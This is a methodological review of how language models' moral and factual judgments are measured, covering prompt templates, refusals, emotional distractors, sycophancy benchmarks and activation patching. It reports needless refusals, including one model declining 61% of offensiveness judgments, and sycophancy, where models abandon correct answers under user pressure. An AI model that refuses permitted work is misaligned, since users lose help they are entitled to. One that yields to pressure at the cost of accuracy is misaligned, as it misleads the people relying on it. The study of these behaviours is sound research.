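A template can also make sense for some topics but not others. "How wrong is it to {action}?" presupposes that the action is wrong, so it suits stealing but not visiting a friend. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that a supplied text can't answer, includes several related cases in which some short evaluative questions should be answered and others declined. If the text says that a data breach exposed personal information, the expected answer to "Is the data breach good?" is "No". If the text gives a car's price but nothing to compare it with, the model should decline to say whether the car is expensive. It should also decline to answer "Is lying always wrong?"

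The answer scale may not suit the topic either. In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, the automatic check flagged 121 responses from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals. In 118 of them, the model discussed the dilemma but declined to put a moral question on a numerical scale. When the scale fits poorly, other models may infer what the researcher meant and answer that instead, in which case the score measures a different construct.

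### Different kinds of "good"

"Wrong" means incorrect when applied to a sum and impermissible when applied to a theft. If a template asks whether something is right or wrong, the same answer can express different judgments for different topics. A cue word such as "morally" can indicate which judgment the researcher wants, but models don't always apply the standard in the prompt.

The value entanglement study by Cho and colleagues is the most thorough test of this, because each prompt named the kind of value to rate from −10 to +10. Morality varied independently of grammar in one set of 68 sentences and of the price of a background object in another 68. In the second set, for example, the narrator donates a kidney while the nurse wears either a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega.

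For comparison, two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the first set, one group for morality and the other for grammar. Their average ratings were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05), so people judged grammar largely separately from the act described. Retail prices were the standard for the second set.

Many open-weight models did worse. Moral and grammar ratings correlated at 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and at 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. People gave the sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" an average of 8.22 for grammar, while Qwen2.5 7B gave it −3.77. Price ratings followed morality in more models, including some closed ones, which are available only through the developer's service.

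| Model | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (closed) | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Cho and colleagues report that closed models did not confuse grammar with morality. This is true of the recent ones, but in the detailed results, the older GPT-3.5's grammar ratings correlated with human moral ratings at 0.56. Among recent closed models, small ones such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed the price effect, while the larger GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

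The confusion mostly ran in one direction. Gemma 3 27B's moral ratings correlated at 0.98 with people's moral ratings and at only 0.06 with their grammar ratings, so bad grammar hardly affected the model's moral ratings. Cho and colleagues aren't certain of the cause, but they suggest that training may emphasize moral judgment more rigorously than other kinds. In a topic-swapping study, moral content is therefore more likely to distort a non-moral rating than the reverse.

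If describing wrongdoing lowers every grammar rating by the same amount, it shifts the intercept. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 27B, the effect of grammatical errors also depended on how moral the act was, which is a change in loading. The bias in the average grammar rating depends on which items are chosen. Biases could partly cancel in a set with equal numbers of good and bad deeds, but the average would be too low in a set of mostly bad deeds.

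### Testing the effect by changing the prompt and the model

Cho and colleagues repeated the ratings with three changes to the prompt, using the models that had originally shown a significant correlation. They added a definition of the kind of value, added examples of rated sentences, or had the model reason step by step before rating.

| Change to the prompt | Correlation with grammar still significant (of 11 models) | Correlation with price still significant (of 19 models) |
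|---|---|---|
| Definition | 6 | 5 |
| Rated examples | 10 | 16 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0 | 4 |

Defining economic value as the market price of the purchasable good in the sentence removed the significant correlation in 14 of 19 models. Without that definition, some of them may have been unsure whether to price the watch or the whole scene, including the kidney donation. That would be a poor fit between the template and the sentence as much as a confusion between kinds of value. The template can also determine how much a topic's moral content affects the score. With the same sentences, the effect was strong in many models when the template demanded an immediate number, and small or absent when it allowed reasoning.

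To test whether moral content causes the distortion, Cho and colleagues altered the internal activity of three open models. They subtracted a model's average activity on 48 sentences about bad acts from its average on 48 sentences about good ones, which gave a direction associated with morality. They then reversed the activity along that direction while the model was rating sentences:

x′ = x − 2(d · x)d

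Here x is the model's activity, written as a list of numbers, and d is the direction, scaled to length 1. A component of 3 along d becomes −3, and the rest of the activity stays the same.

In Qwen2.5 7B, this intervention lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. But it made the model's price ratings more accurate, raising their correlation with actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the most effective layer. Grammar ratings also improved, and the other two models behaved similarly. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change.

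This is good evidence that moral information interferes with the other ratings, though how is unclear. If morality simply added to the price rating, reversing it should have pushed the ratings just as far the other way. Perhaps the reversal at one layer partly offset what the other layers contributed. Removing the component, using a factor of 1 instead of 2, did not reliably affect even the moral ratings, and the researchers don't know why.

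The study also covers only 17 different actions in each set of 68 sentences, and the four versions of each action are not independent evidence about morality. It includes no factual claims, and no model rated its confidence. It therefore shows that a topic's moral content can affect an unrelated score, but not how large the effect would be for "How confident are you that {claim}?"

### Familiarity and emotional charge

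Descriptions of terrible acts and ungrammatical sentences may both be rare in training text, so a model that rated unfamiliar sentences low would appear to confuse morality with grammar. Cho and colleagues checked this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is for a model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity had no significant correlation with moral ratings, and the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was 0.49 after accounting for perplexity. In a new set of sentences with matched perplexity, the correlation was 0.40.

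Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain this result, but it could still matter for a confidence template. "Stealing is wrong" is a common saying, and few factual claims in a typical test set appear nearly as often in ordinary text. Some of that repetition may justify a higher confidence score, but if the familiar wording alone raises the score, the intercept has shifted.

Emotion is much harder to separate from morality. When Claude Opus 4.8 rated the original sentences for both morality and pleasantness, the two ratings correlated at 1.00. Cho and colleagues then wrote new sentences that combined pleasant circumstances with bad acts and unpleasant circumstances with good ones. The correlation was still 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set.

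Another set of sentences had no moral content but varied in pleasantness, from the first warm day after winter to a dead rat behind a cupboard. Pleasantness correlated significantly with grammar ratings in only one of the 11 models that had confused grammar with morality. But all 11 correlations were positive, averaging 0.18 compared with 0.37 for morality, so pleasantness may have had a small effect. It had a larger effect on price, where the correlation was significant in 8 of 19 models and reached 0.85 in Qwen2.5 7B, higher than the figure for morality.

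*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* shows that emotional text can also change moral verdicts when the moral question stays the same. The researchers put a short story before each item, chosen from ten pleasant ones (such as a picnic), ten neutral ones (such as getting ready for work) and ten unpleasant ones (such as a foul smell). They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from a duty.

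On MoralChoice scenarios with an obvious right answer, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose that answer by an average of 30 percentage points. Most of that drop was probably not due to emotion. For every model, results were at most 9 points lower with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones, so neutral stories alone must have lowered Llama's probability by about 20 points. The evidence of an emotional effect is clearer for Gemma 3 4B. When it judged other people's everyday behavior, unpleasant stories raised the probability of the verdict "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no story and by 53 points compared with a neutral story.

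A change in a consistent direction, like Gemma's, shifts the intercept. Other changes varied in direction from item to item, which adds noise. On dilemmas without an obvious answer, the stories changed the models' probabilities by an average of 10 to 21 points in absolute value. In three of the four models, these changes were larger than those on the clear cases. On 250 longer conflicts from Reddit, the effects had no consistent direction across models.

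Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and reasoning made little difference for Qwen3 4B, the only model tested with it. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that a story about a messy roommate might have put the person in a bad mood and so affected what they would do. If a model interprets the question as being about what someone is likely to do, a foul smell has some relevance.

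Three of the four models were small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1. The study had no factual items, so it can't show whether moral judgments are more sensitive to emotion than factual ones. Even if both are equally sensitive, emotional charge would still bias a comparison whose moral topics are more upsetting than its factual ones.

### Caution and hedging

Few studies directly compare how often models refuse moral and factual questions under the same template. One of the closest is *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which measured needless refusals in older open models assigned different personas. When the prompt did not require an answer, Llama 2 7B refused 61% of requests to judge whether something was offensive, and Llama 3 8B refused 55%. Judgments of politeness followed a similar but weaker pattern. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, refusals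 were less of a problem and barely varied with the wording of the prompt.

Moral topics may not always attract the most caution. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and the authority of AI systems. The models promoted their own opinions most on moral dilemmas and least on public policy. When a user was leaning toward one side of a policy question, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, while each of the other four did so in at most a quarter. A set of "moral" topics that includes abortion and euthanasia might therefore measure caution about politics. The study had no questions with a known factual answer, so it doesn't measure the gap between moral and factual judgments.

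Some of this caution is intentional. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets different standards of neutrality for different kinds of question, and requires balanced presentation for questions about what someone should do. A model trained to meet such a standard would sound less certain about ethics even if it had a definite view. If the training lowers all moral scores by 0.10, it shifts the intercept. If it pulls every score halfway toward 0.50, 0.90 becomes 0.70 and 0.60 becomes 0.55, which halves the loading.

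Caution can also depend on which side of an issue the claim supports. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that 11 models hedged more on the "con" side of 14 political topics than on the "pro" side. The difference averaged 0.43 on a five-point scale and was in the same direction in all 16 languages tested. A researcher who writes most moral claims as prohibitions may therefore get different scores from one who writes them as permissions.

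Counting hedging words in free text can mislead because a word's meaning can change with context. "Reasonable" and "valid" sound cautious, but when van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 200 uses of such terms in models' moral explanations, none was a hedge. About two-thirds were plain verdicts, such as "Your reaction is reasonable". A word count that included these terms would make models look less certain about morals than they are. Counting hedges also doesn't reveal refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found no hedging in the refusals it coded from 16 models, which mostly declined without expressing doubt.

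### Refusals as missing data

Many researchers drop an item when a model refuses to answer it. Models tend to refuse particular topics rather than refusing at random, so dropping these items leaves a less contentious set of questions than the researcher started with. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compared models with European survey respondents, excluded from its main analysis the questions that at least one model always refused. These included the two questions that people skipped most often, which asked about their own position on the left-right scale and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

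Refusals can reverse a comparison between a model's confidence in moral claims and its confidence in factual ones. In an invented example, a model answers all 100 factual claims with an average confidence of 0.80. It would rate 50 uncontroversial moral claims at 0.90 and 50 contested ones at 0.60, but it refuses to rate 40 of the contested ones. Its average for the 60 moral claims it answers is 0.85, which is higher than its factual average. If it had answered all 100 moral claims, the average would have been 0.75, which is lower.

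| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Moral average | Gap (moral minus factual) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the scores the model would have given | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Drop them | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| Count each as 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| Count each as 0 | 0.51 | −0.29 |
| Count each as 1 | 0.91 | +0.11 |

Dropping the refusals makes the model look more confident about morals than about facts, because most of the remaining moral claims are the easy ones. The last two rows give the range the gap must fall in, however the model would have answered the refused items. On a scale from 0 to 1, the width of this range is the sum of the refusal rates for moral and factual items. At 40%, the range is too wide to determine even the direction of the gap. At 2%, the refusals could change the gap by at most 0.02.

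The MoralChoice researchers counted a refusal as 0.50, which suits an undecided model but not one with a definite view. On policy questions, Pradhan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer avoided verdicts equally often. When the researchers forced the models to choose a side, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on only 4%. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) likewise found that a refusal can hide a moral judgment. They asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or open to justified exceptions. The models refused 75% of these requests, although in most cases they recognized the reasons against the rule.

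Refusal rates also depend on the template. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Gemma 2 9B gave no usable answer to 99.2% of direct yes-or-no questions, but to only 12.4% of direct questions that asked it to choose between two options in a dilemma. Most of the other models answered nearly everything. A researcher who drops refusals would therefore compare different sets of topics across templates and models.

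Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested three small models for bias using scenarios about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Dropping the refusals hid this difference. Scoring them made North Koreans appear to face less bias, because Llama refused more prompts about them and the scoring tools that could distinguish biased from unbiased answers mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased.

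Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the average score of its completed answers. In a topic-swapping study, the groups would be moral and factual items. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) also records refusals separately from answers its program could not read, since only a refusal shows that the model declined. Filters can miss refusals, however. In a second dataset, Kashif and colleagues found that Llama refused prompts about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as prompts about Americans. The ratio would have been 1.15 if the filter had recognized "I can't" only with a straight apostrophe, because 20 of the refusals about North Koreans used a curly one.

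## What does a measured gap between moral and factual topics show?

A gap between moral and factual scores may show that a model treats the two domains differently, but it can also come from the researcher's choice of items. Kim and Flanigan asked whether models under social pressure can tell good advice from bad, and whether they do so as well on moral questions as on factual ones. They reported a striking gap and published enough of their numbers for readers to test its source.

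### Harmful and beneficial compliance

Each model first answered every item without pressure. Kim and Flanigan then put a note before the same question that claimed either that experts endorsed an option or that most respondents had chosen it. Each kind of note came in weak, medium and strong wordings, with a slot for the option's letter so that the same note could recommend the benchmark's answer or the opposite one. The models worked under three sets of instructions: a plain one, one that asked for brief reasoning, and one that told them not to conform to outside opinion. This makes 36 conditions for each of 3,000 items, and nine models gave 972,000 responses in total.

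Two rates summarize the results. The harmful compliance rate is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when the note recommends the wrong option. The beneficial compliance rate is the share of initially incorrect answers that it corrects when the note recommends the right option. Their ratio is

A = beneficial compliance / harmful compliance

A model with A = 2 accepts corrections at twice the rate at which it accepts bad advice. With A = 1, it accepts both equally often. The main results come from the strong notes and the plain instruction:

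| Average over nine models | Factual items | Moral items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Harmful compliance | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Beneficial compliance | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| A | 1.58 | 1.04 |

The last row averages the nine models' separate ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the two rates above it (1.26 for factual items). GPT-4o's factual ratio of 3.26 raises the factual average considerably, while three models have factual ratios below 1. The moral ratios vary much less, from 0.92 to 1.17.

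Kim and Flanigan conclude that models are "direction-blind" about morality. They suggest that a model can check the note against information it already has when the question is factual, but has nothing to check it against when the question is moral, so it follows good and bad advice alike. The factual ratio rose with a model's factual accuracy but the moral ratio did not, so they doubt that more capable models will solve the problem.

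They checked two other explanations for the difference. If it arose because models were less sure of their moral answers, it should disappear among confident answers. But in the seven models this check covers, harmful compliance was still 41.2% for moral items and 19.3% for factual ones when a model had given its first answer a probability above 0.9. If the difference arose because moral items were ambiguous, it should disappear on items where at least seven of the nine models initially agreed, but A was still 0.94 for moral items and 1.77 for factual ones.

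### Why uninformative labels make A equal 1

Suppose a model answers "Option A" to a moral question. A note recommending B counts as misleading if the benchmark's label is A and helpful if the label is B, but the model reads the same text in both cases. The label only determines whether the researcher counts a change of answer as harm or benefit.

Let d(i) be the probability that a model drops its answer to item i when a note recommends the other option. Then

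harmful compliance = average of d(i) over items where the answer matches the label

beneficial compliance = average of d(i) over items where it does not

If the labels are unrelated to the model's answers and to how readily it changes them, these two groups of items are a random split of one set. Their averages will be about the same, and A will be about 1, whether the model changes its answer 5% or 95% of the time. A exceeds 1 only if the model changes its correct answers less readily than its incorrect ones.

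A can also change with accuracy even when the model responds to pressure in the same way throughout. In an invented example, a model knows the answers to some items and guesses the rest, getting half its guesses right. Under pressure, it drops 20% of the answers it knows and 40% of its guesses.

| Accuracy | Share of items it knows | Harmful compliance | Beneficial compliance | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
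| 50% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 20% | 33% | 40% | 1.2 |
| 70% | 40% | 29% | 40% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 60% | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 80% | 22% | 40% | 1.8 |

Suppose a model makes no distinction between moral and factual topics. A researcher who used items of the first kind for morals and items of the third kind for facts would still get a ratio of 1.0 for morals and 1.4 for facts.

The moral items in Kim and Flanigan's study belong in the first row. Accuracy on them ranged from 47.9% to 53.4%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored highest. The near-chance accuracy of every model also explains why the moral ratio did not rise with capability.

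Shuffling the factual labels would have the same effect on the factual results. GPT-4o dropped 6.4% of its correct factual answers and 20.9% of its incorrect ones, or about 8.6% of all its factual answers. With shuffled labels, both rates would be close to 8.6%, and A would fall from 3.26 to about 1 even though the responses were the same.

The other moral results offer less support than they seem to, because they all use the same labels. Asking for brief reasoning raised both kinds of moral compliance to about 51%, and telling models not to conform lowered them to 16.3% and 17.2%. Kim and Flanigan take this to mean that simple prompting can't restore models' sensitivity to direction. But if the labels are uninformative, anything that makes a model more or less willing to change its answer will raise or lower both rates together.

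### Did the moral labels carry any information?

The models often agreed with each other on the moral questions, which one would not expect if their accuracy was near 50% simply because the questions were very hard. Kim and Flanigan's sample sizes imply that at least seven of the nine models agreed on 1,349 of the 2,000 moral items (67%), compared with 635 of the 1,000 factual items (64%). Nine models guessing independently would reach that level of agreement on only 18% of items, so something about the moral items was leading different models to the same answers.

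On items where at least seven models agreed, individual answers matched the benchmark's moral label 51% of the time (12,390 of 24,282) and its factual label 78% of the time (8,888 of 11,430). The counts include each answer twice, once for each kind of note, which doesn't affect the percentages. Restricting the analysis to these items was a sensible way to remove ambiguous ones, but it could not reveal a mismatch between answers and labels because Kim and Flanigan deliberately selected the items without looking at the labels.

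Several faults could produce strong agreement and chance accuracy together. The models may have shared a preference for one letter, which would give chance accuracy because each letter was the benchmark answer for half of the items. The researchers may have mistakenly switched the options or labels on some items when they rewrote them as choices between A and B. Or the rewritten question may not have matched the label, for example by asking whether an act is acceptable when the label records whether an excuse for it is reasonable. Readers can't tell which of these, if any, happened because Kim and Flanigan print their notes and instructions but not the wording of the moral items. A fault would have to be specific to the moral items, since GPT-4o scored 84.7% on factual items in the same format.

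The confidence check doesn't rule out these faults, because a model's confidence in "Option A" can come from the letter or the layout rather than from a moral judgment. On factual items, harmful compliance fell steadily as confidence rose, from 57.7% in the lowest band to 19.3% in the highest. On moral items, it was 19.6% in the lowest band and 41.2% in the highest, so the most confident answers were not the most firmly held. This pattern is hard to interpret, though, because different models may dominate different bands.

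Other researchers have obtained much higher scores on ETHICS, the benchmark that supplied the moral items. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one model, given no example answers in the prompt, scored 71% on commonsense morality, 87% on virtue, and 50% on both deontology (duties and excuses) and justice. The average is 64% when the four parts are weighted equally, as they were in Kim and Flanigan's sample. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 ways of prompting on a small set of commonsense items, and the best prompt for each of four large models produced scores of 92% to 96%.

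GPT-4o scored 94% on the commonsense part of *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS. It scored just 45% on the virtue part, but a model gets credit there only if it labels every related example correctly. Smaller models are less consistent. Kim and Flanigan tested Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, as did *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), where the two models' F1 scores range from below 0.5 to 0.90, depending on the part of the benchmark and the conditions.

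These studies used different wordings and selections of items, so none is a direct replication. Still, if GPT-4o had answered 90% of the commonsense items correctly and guessed on the other three parts, it would have scored about 60%. With 2,000 items, chance would shift that score by only about two points either way, so a score of 48.6% is hard to explain unless something went wrong with the items, the labels or the way the models read them.

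### What can be said for the original conclusion

Kim and Flanigan could reply that some models really are at chance on parts of ETHICS, and that their ratio describes this correctly. If a model's moral answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, a user who pushes it toward the other option is as likely to make the answer worse as better. The model's compliance then doesn't indicate whether the answer has improved, which is how they define direction-blindness. This is true, but it follows from the model's accuracy before any note appeared. It would also be true of a model that answered every moral question correctly but had its answers marked at random.

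A better defense is that models may abandon moral answers more readily, regardless of how the answers are labeled. Combining the rates for correct and incorrect answers, weighted by accuracy, gives an overall rate that doesn't depend on the labels. When a note opposed their answers, the nine models dropped an average of 37% of the moral ones and 34% of the factual ones. The moral rate was higher in seven of the nine, including GPT-4o-mini, where it was 65% compared with 37%. Kim and Flanigan state that harmful compliance was higher for moral answers in all nine models, but their table has two exceptions. The larger is Llama 3.2 1B, which dropped 67.9% of its correct factual answers and only 11.5% of its correct moral ones.

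This is real evidence, but a badly worded question would also make answers easier to change. The note may also be a stronger reason to reconsider in one domain than in the other. An expert's opinion is ordinary evidence about monetary policy, but people disagree about whether anyone is an expert on right and wrong. Most of the notes also use the word "correct", which raises the difficulties about truth and morality discussed earlier.

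The deciding control would be a set of moral items that the models answer about as accurately as the factual ones, say 75%, with the same spread of confidence. If A stayed near 1, the models would be failing to use moral knowledge that they demonstrably have. If A rose to the factual level, low accuracy would explain the original gap. Kim and Flanigan could start with their existing data by calculating accuracy and A separately for each part of ETHICS, then examining any part where the models beat chance.

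Researchers would also need to rule out a preference for one letter. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a suitable screen, which keeps a question only if the model answers it correctly both before and after the options are swapped. A model that always chooses "A" can't pass. The screen is not enough by itself, because even if the labels were random, about half of a model's stable answers would count as correct. Researchers also have to check the accuracy before screening.

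### SycEval and the answer named in the template

Kim and Flanigan used identical notes in both domains, which avoided a different problem, where the template changes along with the property under study. SycEval, a benchmark of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy), is a clear example. On mathematics problems, models gave in slightly more often when an objection came before their answer (61.75%) than when it came afterward (56.52%), and SycEval attributed the difference to timing. It found no significant difference on medical questions.

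Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that objections made before and after the model's answer differed in content as well as timing. A user who objects before the model answers has to name a rival answer. In the two milder of SycEval's four versions, a user who objected afterward said only that the model was wrong. Gupta and colleagues wrote the missing version, an objection that comes after the answer and names a rival, which let them vary timing and naming separately.

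| Model and task | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free-form answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, free-form answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The figures are percentage-point changes in how often the model ended up with the user's answer. Naming an answer had a considerable effect every time. When both objections named an answer, objecting earlier made models give in less often in three of the five tests, the reverse of the published result.

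In Llama's free-form answers, adding a name raised the rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points in the two milder versions of the objection, but by only a few points in the two stronger ones, where SycEval's template already contained a name. Adding a name therefore had a large effect only where the templates differed. Gupta and colleagues tested only small open models, while SycEval tested larger commercial ones, so the audit doesn't show how much of the original difference came from naming.

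An instruction included only to make answers easier to score can change how a model answers. Gupta and colleagues moved the request for a one-letter answer from the objection to the original question. On 36 questions that both models could answer, this raised the rate at which Qwen2.5 3B gave in to the objection by 19.0 points and lowered the rate for Qwen3 4B by 7.8 points. The wording of the request also changed slightly, but that is unlikely to explain effects in opposite directions. A study comparing moral and factual topics could have the same problem if it takes items from existing datasets and keeps each dataset's instructions.

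The remedy for both studies is to add the condition that the original design left out. For SycEval, that is a late objection that names an answer, and for Kim and Flanigan's study, it is a set of moral items on which accuracy is well above chance.

### Comparisons that don't depend on moral labels

A researcher can also study pressure on moral judgments without deciding which judgments are correct. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven recent models 240 short moral stories from ETHICS. After a model gave its verdict, the user expressed an opinion or challenged the answer, and the model answered again. A matched control was identical except that it omitted the user's remark. The effect of pressure is the difference in how often the verdict changed with and without the remark, so random changes and bad labels can't be mistaken for it.

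Six of the models also answered arithmetic puzzles about two counters that change by fixed rules. The models differed in which domain was more vulnerable. When the user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite verdict, GPT-5 mini's answers to items it was unsure about shifted 60.9 points more on moral stories than on arithmetic. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the difference was 64.9 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 68 to 75 points on arithmetic but by only 13.1 on the full set of moral stories. That contrast is partly due to the items, because Huang and Zhang chose arithmetic puzzles that were difficult for each model, while most of the moral stories were easy to decide.

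On average, the same remark had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's initial verdicts varied from run to run than on stories where all 21 agreed. Harmful compliance in Kim and Flanigan's study differed between domains by about 5 points, so a small difference in how certain the models were about the moral and factual items could produce a gap of that size.

Even on questions with a known right answer, models do not reliably accept good advice more often than bad. When challenged with the same confident opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong arithmetic answers 51.1 percentage points more often than correct ones. It usually redid the calculation, so the user's remark served as a request to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new calculation, and it gave up correct answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. A single average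 for factual questions would hide this difference between the models.

A moral-factual gap may also appear with one kind of user remark but not with another. The models' ranking by how much they shifted after a contrary opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking after a bare challenge, with an average correlation of −0.01. On the moral stories, GPT-5 mini shifted by 38.1 points when the user stated an opinion, but by 4.7 when the user said only "I don't think your answer is right".

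Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, went further and wrote the model's first answer themselves. They followed 30 lineages of open models from 10 families through training and tested 741 saved versions on 240 moral stories, and some of those versions on 240 factual claims as well. Every item appeared once with each possible verdict as the model's first answer. Unlike in the ratio A, a model's initial accuracy therefore can't determine which answers come under pressure. For the factual items, one model rewrote the source answers as claims without being told which were true, another labeled the claims blind, and the researchers kept only those whose label agreed with the source.

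A neutral remark served as the control for each opinion or challenge. One early version of OLMo 3 7B abandoned the verdict attributed to it 46% of the time when the user said only that they had been looking at the question again. Without this control, the model would have seemed to give in to pressure nearly half the time.

The main result was similar in both domains. The items on which a finished model yielded most depended heavily on the later stages of its own training, and a sibling model built from the same base often yielded on different items. However, a model's behavior without pressure explained a median of 71% of the variation between moral items in how much an opinion moved it, compared with 45% for factual claims. Huang and Cai do not establish the reason for this difference, and moral stories and common misconceptions differ in many ways.

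In their factual results, OLMo 3 7B Instruct also appears insensitive to the direction of advice. The user's opinion moved its verdict by 0.42 when the planted answer was correct and by 0.38 when it was incorrect. This is a single model and a different measure from A, but it suggests that such insensitivity is not limited to moral topics.

### Could a faulty item set produce the same gap?

A fault in one set of items could produce a gap between moral and factual topics even if the model treats the two domains exactly alike. The labels might be random, the questions unclear, or the answers more settled in one set than in the other. Before interpreting the gap, a researcher can assume such a fault and no difference in how the model treats the domains, then work out what the study would have found. If that result matches the measured gap, the gap is not evidence of a difference between moral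 and factual judgment until the researcher has ruled out the fault.

Researchers can often simulate the fault with data they already have. Shuffling the factual labels shows how random labels affect a score, and keeping only the low-confidence factual items shows how unsettled questions affect it. Both tests use only factual items, so morality can't explain any change in the score.

The test also applies to studies without moral labels. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a seven-point scale from one side to the other. They then presented an argument for a position nearer to or further from the model's own. Most models moved substantially toward nearby positions and much less toward distant ones, as people tend to do. When they repeated the experiment on four of the models with factual items, three showed no significant effect of distance.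 One of those three, Qwen 3.7 Max, did not move toward the suggested position at all. Wang and Koch concluded that the effect was specifically moral.

The moral and factual items differed in how settled their answers were. The researchers chose dilemmas with no correct answer and a wide range of initial responses. The factual items had two possible answers, one at each end of the scale, and the researchers used only the 17 of 20 on which a model had already put at least 70% of its probability on the correct side. A model that treated moral and factual questions alike, but did not compromise when it was already confident of the correct answer, would produce the same result. With so few items, an effect of distance could also exist without reaching significance. Wang and Koch acknowledge that 17 items are a weak basis for the claim. More items of the same kind would make the estimate more precise,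 but testing whether the difference has anything to do with morality would require factual questions as open as the dilemmas, such as estimates of an unknown quantity.

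## Do models process moral and factual judgments in the same way?

Suppose a model rates its confidence at 90 both for "Boston is further north than Los Angeles" and for "stealing is wrong". It might reach the first score by comparing two locations it has learned, and the second by reacting to the negative tone of "stealing". The scores would then be equal but measure different things, and a researcher couldn't detect this from the answers alone.

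Examining a model's internal activity can sometimes show whether it processes two kinds of judgment in the same way. In open models with up to 14 billion parameters, researchers have found that largely the same components help the model judge cruelty, bad manners and careless planning. They know less about whether models process moral and factual claims in the same way, because few studies have examined both, and those that did used different templates for each.

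*From Prompts to Constructs* lists the process behind an answer as one of five sources of evidence for validity. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns of "mechanistic substitution", in which a model gets the right answer by matching statistical patterns instead of using the process the construct presupposes. Scores can still be comparable when the processes differ, since people can add two numbers on paper or in their heads and get the same sum. A shared process also doesn't guarantee comparable scores, because a topic or a cue word can push its output up or down.

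### Patching and probing

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and updates it at every layer. Part of each update comes from attention heads, small units that bring in information from earlier in the text. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in these studies, has 512 attention heads.

Activation patching tests whether an attention head influences a model's answer. For example, a researcher runs a model on "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", but replaces one head's output with its output for "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". If the verdict on mocking becomes more favorable, that head contributes to the difference between the two verdicts. The researcher then repeats this for every other head.

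A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's hidden state. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction, and the probe rates a statement as more likely to be true the further its hidden state lies along that direction. A probe shows that the model contains the information, but only an intervention such as patching can show that the model uses it.

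### How a different template makes components look moral

Liga and colleagues asked whether the components that affect moral verdicts respond to moral content, to the judging of conduct by any standard, or just to the word "morally". They began with 73 moral pairs ending in "is morally" and 32 descriptive pairs about topics such as the weather in Paris. The descriptive pairs ended in phrases like "is typically" and used different answer words.

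In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the descriptive ones, but this reflected a general difference between the two sets of pairs rather than specialization in morality. Averaged over all heads, the effects were 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs. When the researchers compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence that also ended in "is morally", the ratio fell to 1.03. The original difference must therefore have come from the template, the answer words or the descriptive subject matter, though this test can't separate the three.

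The researchers corrected for the difference by giving each head a share of the total effect on a pair:

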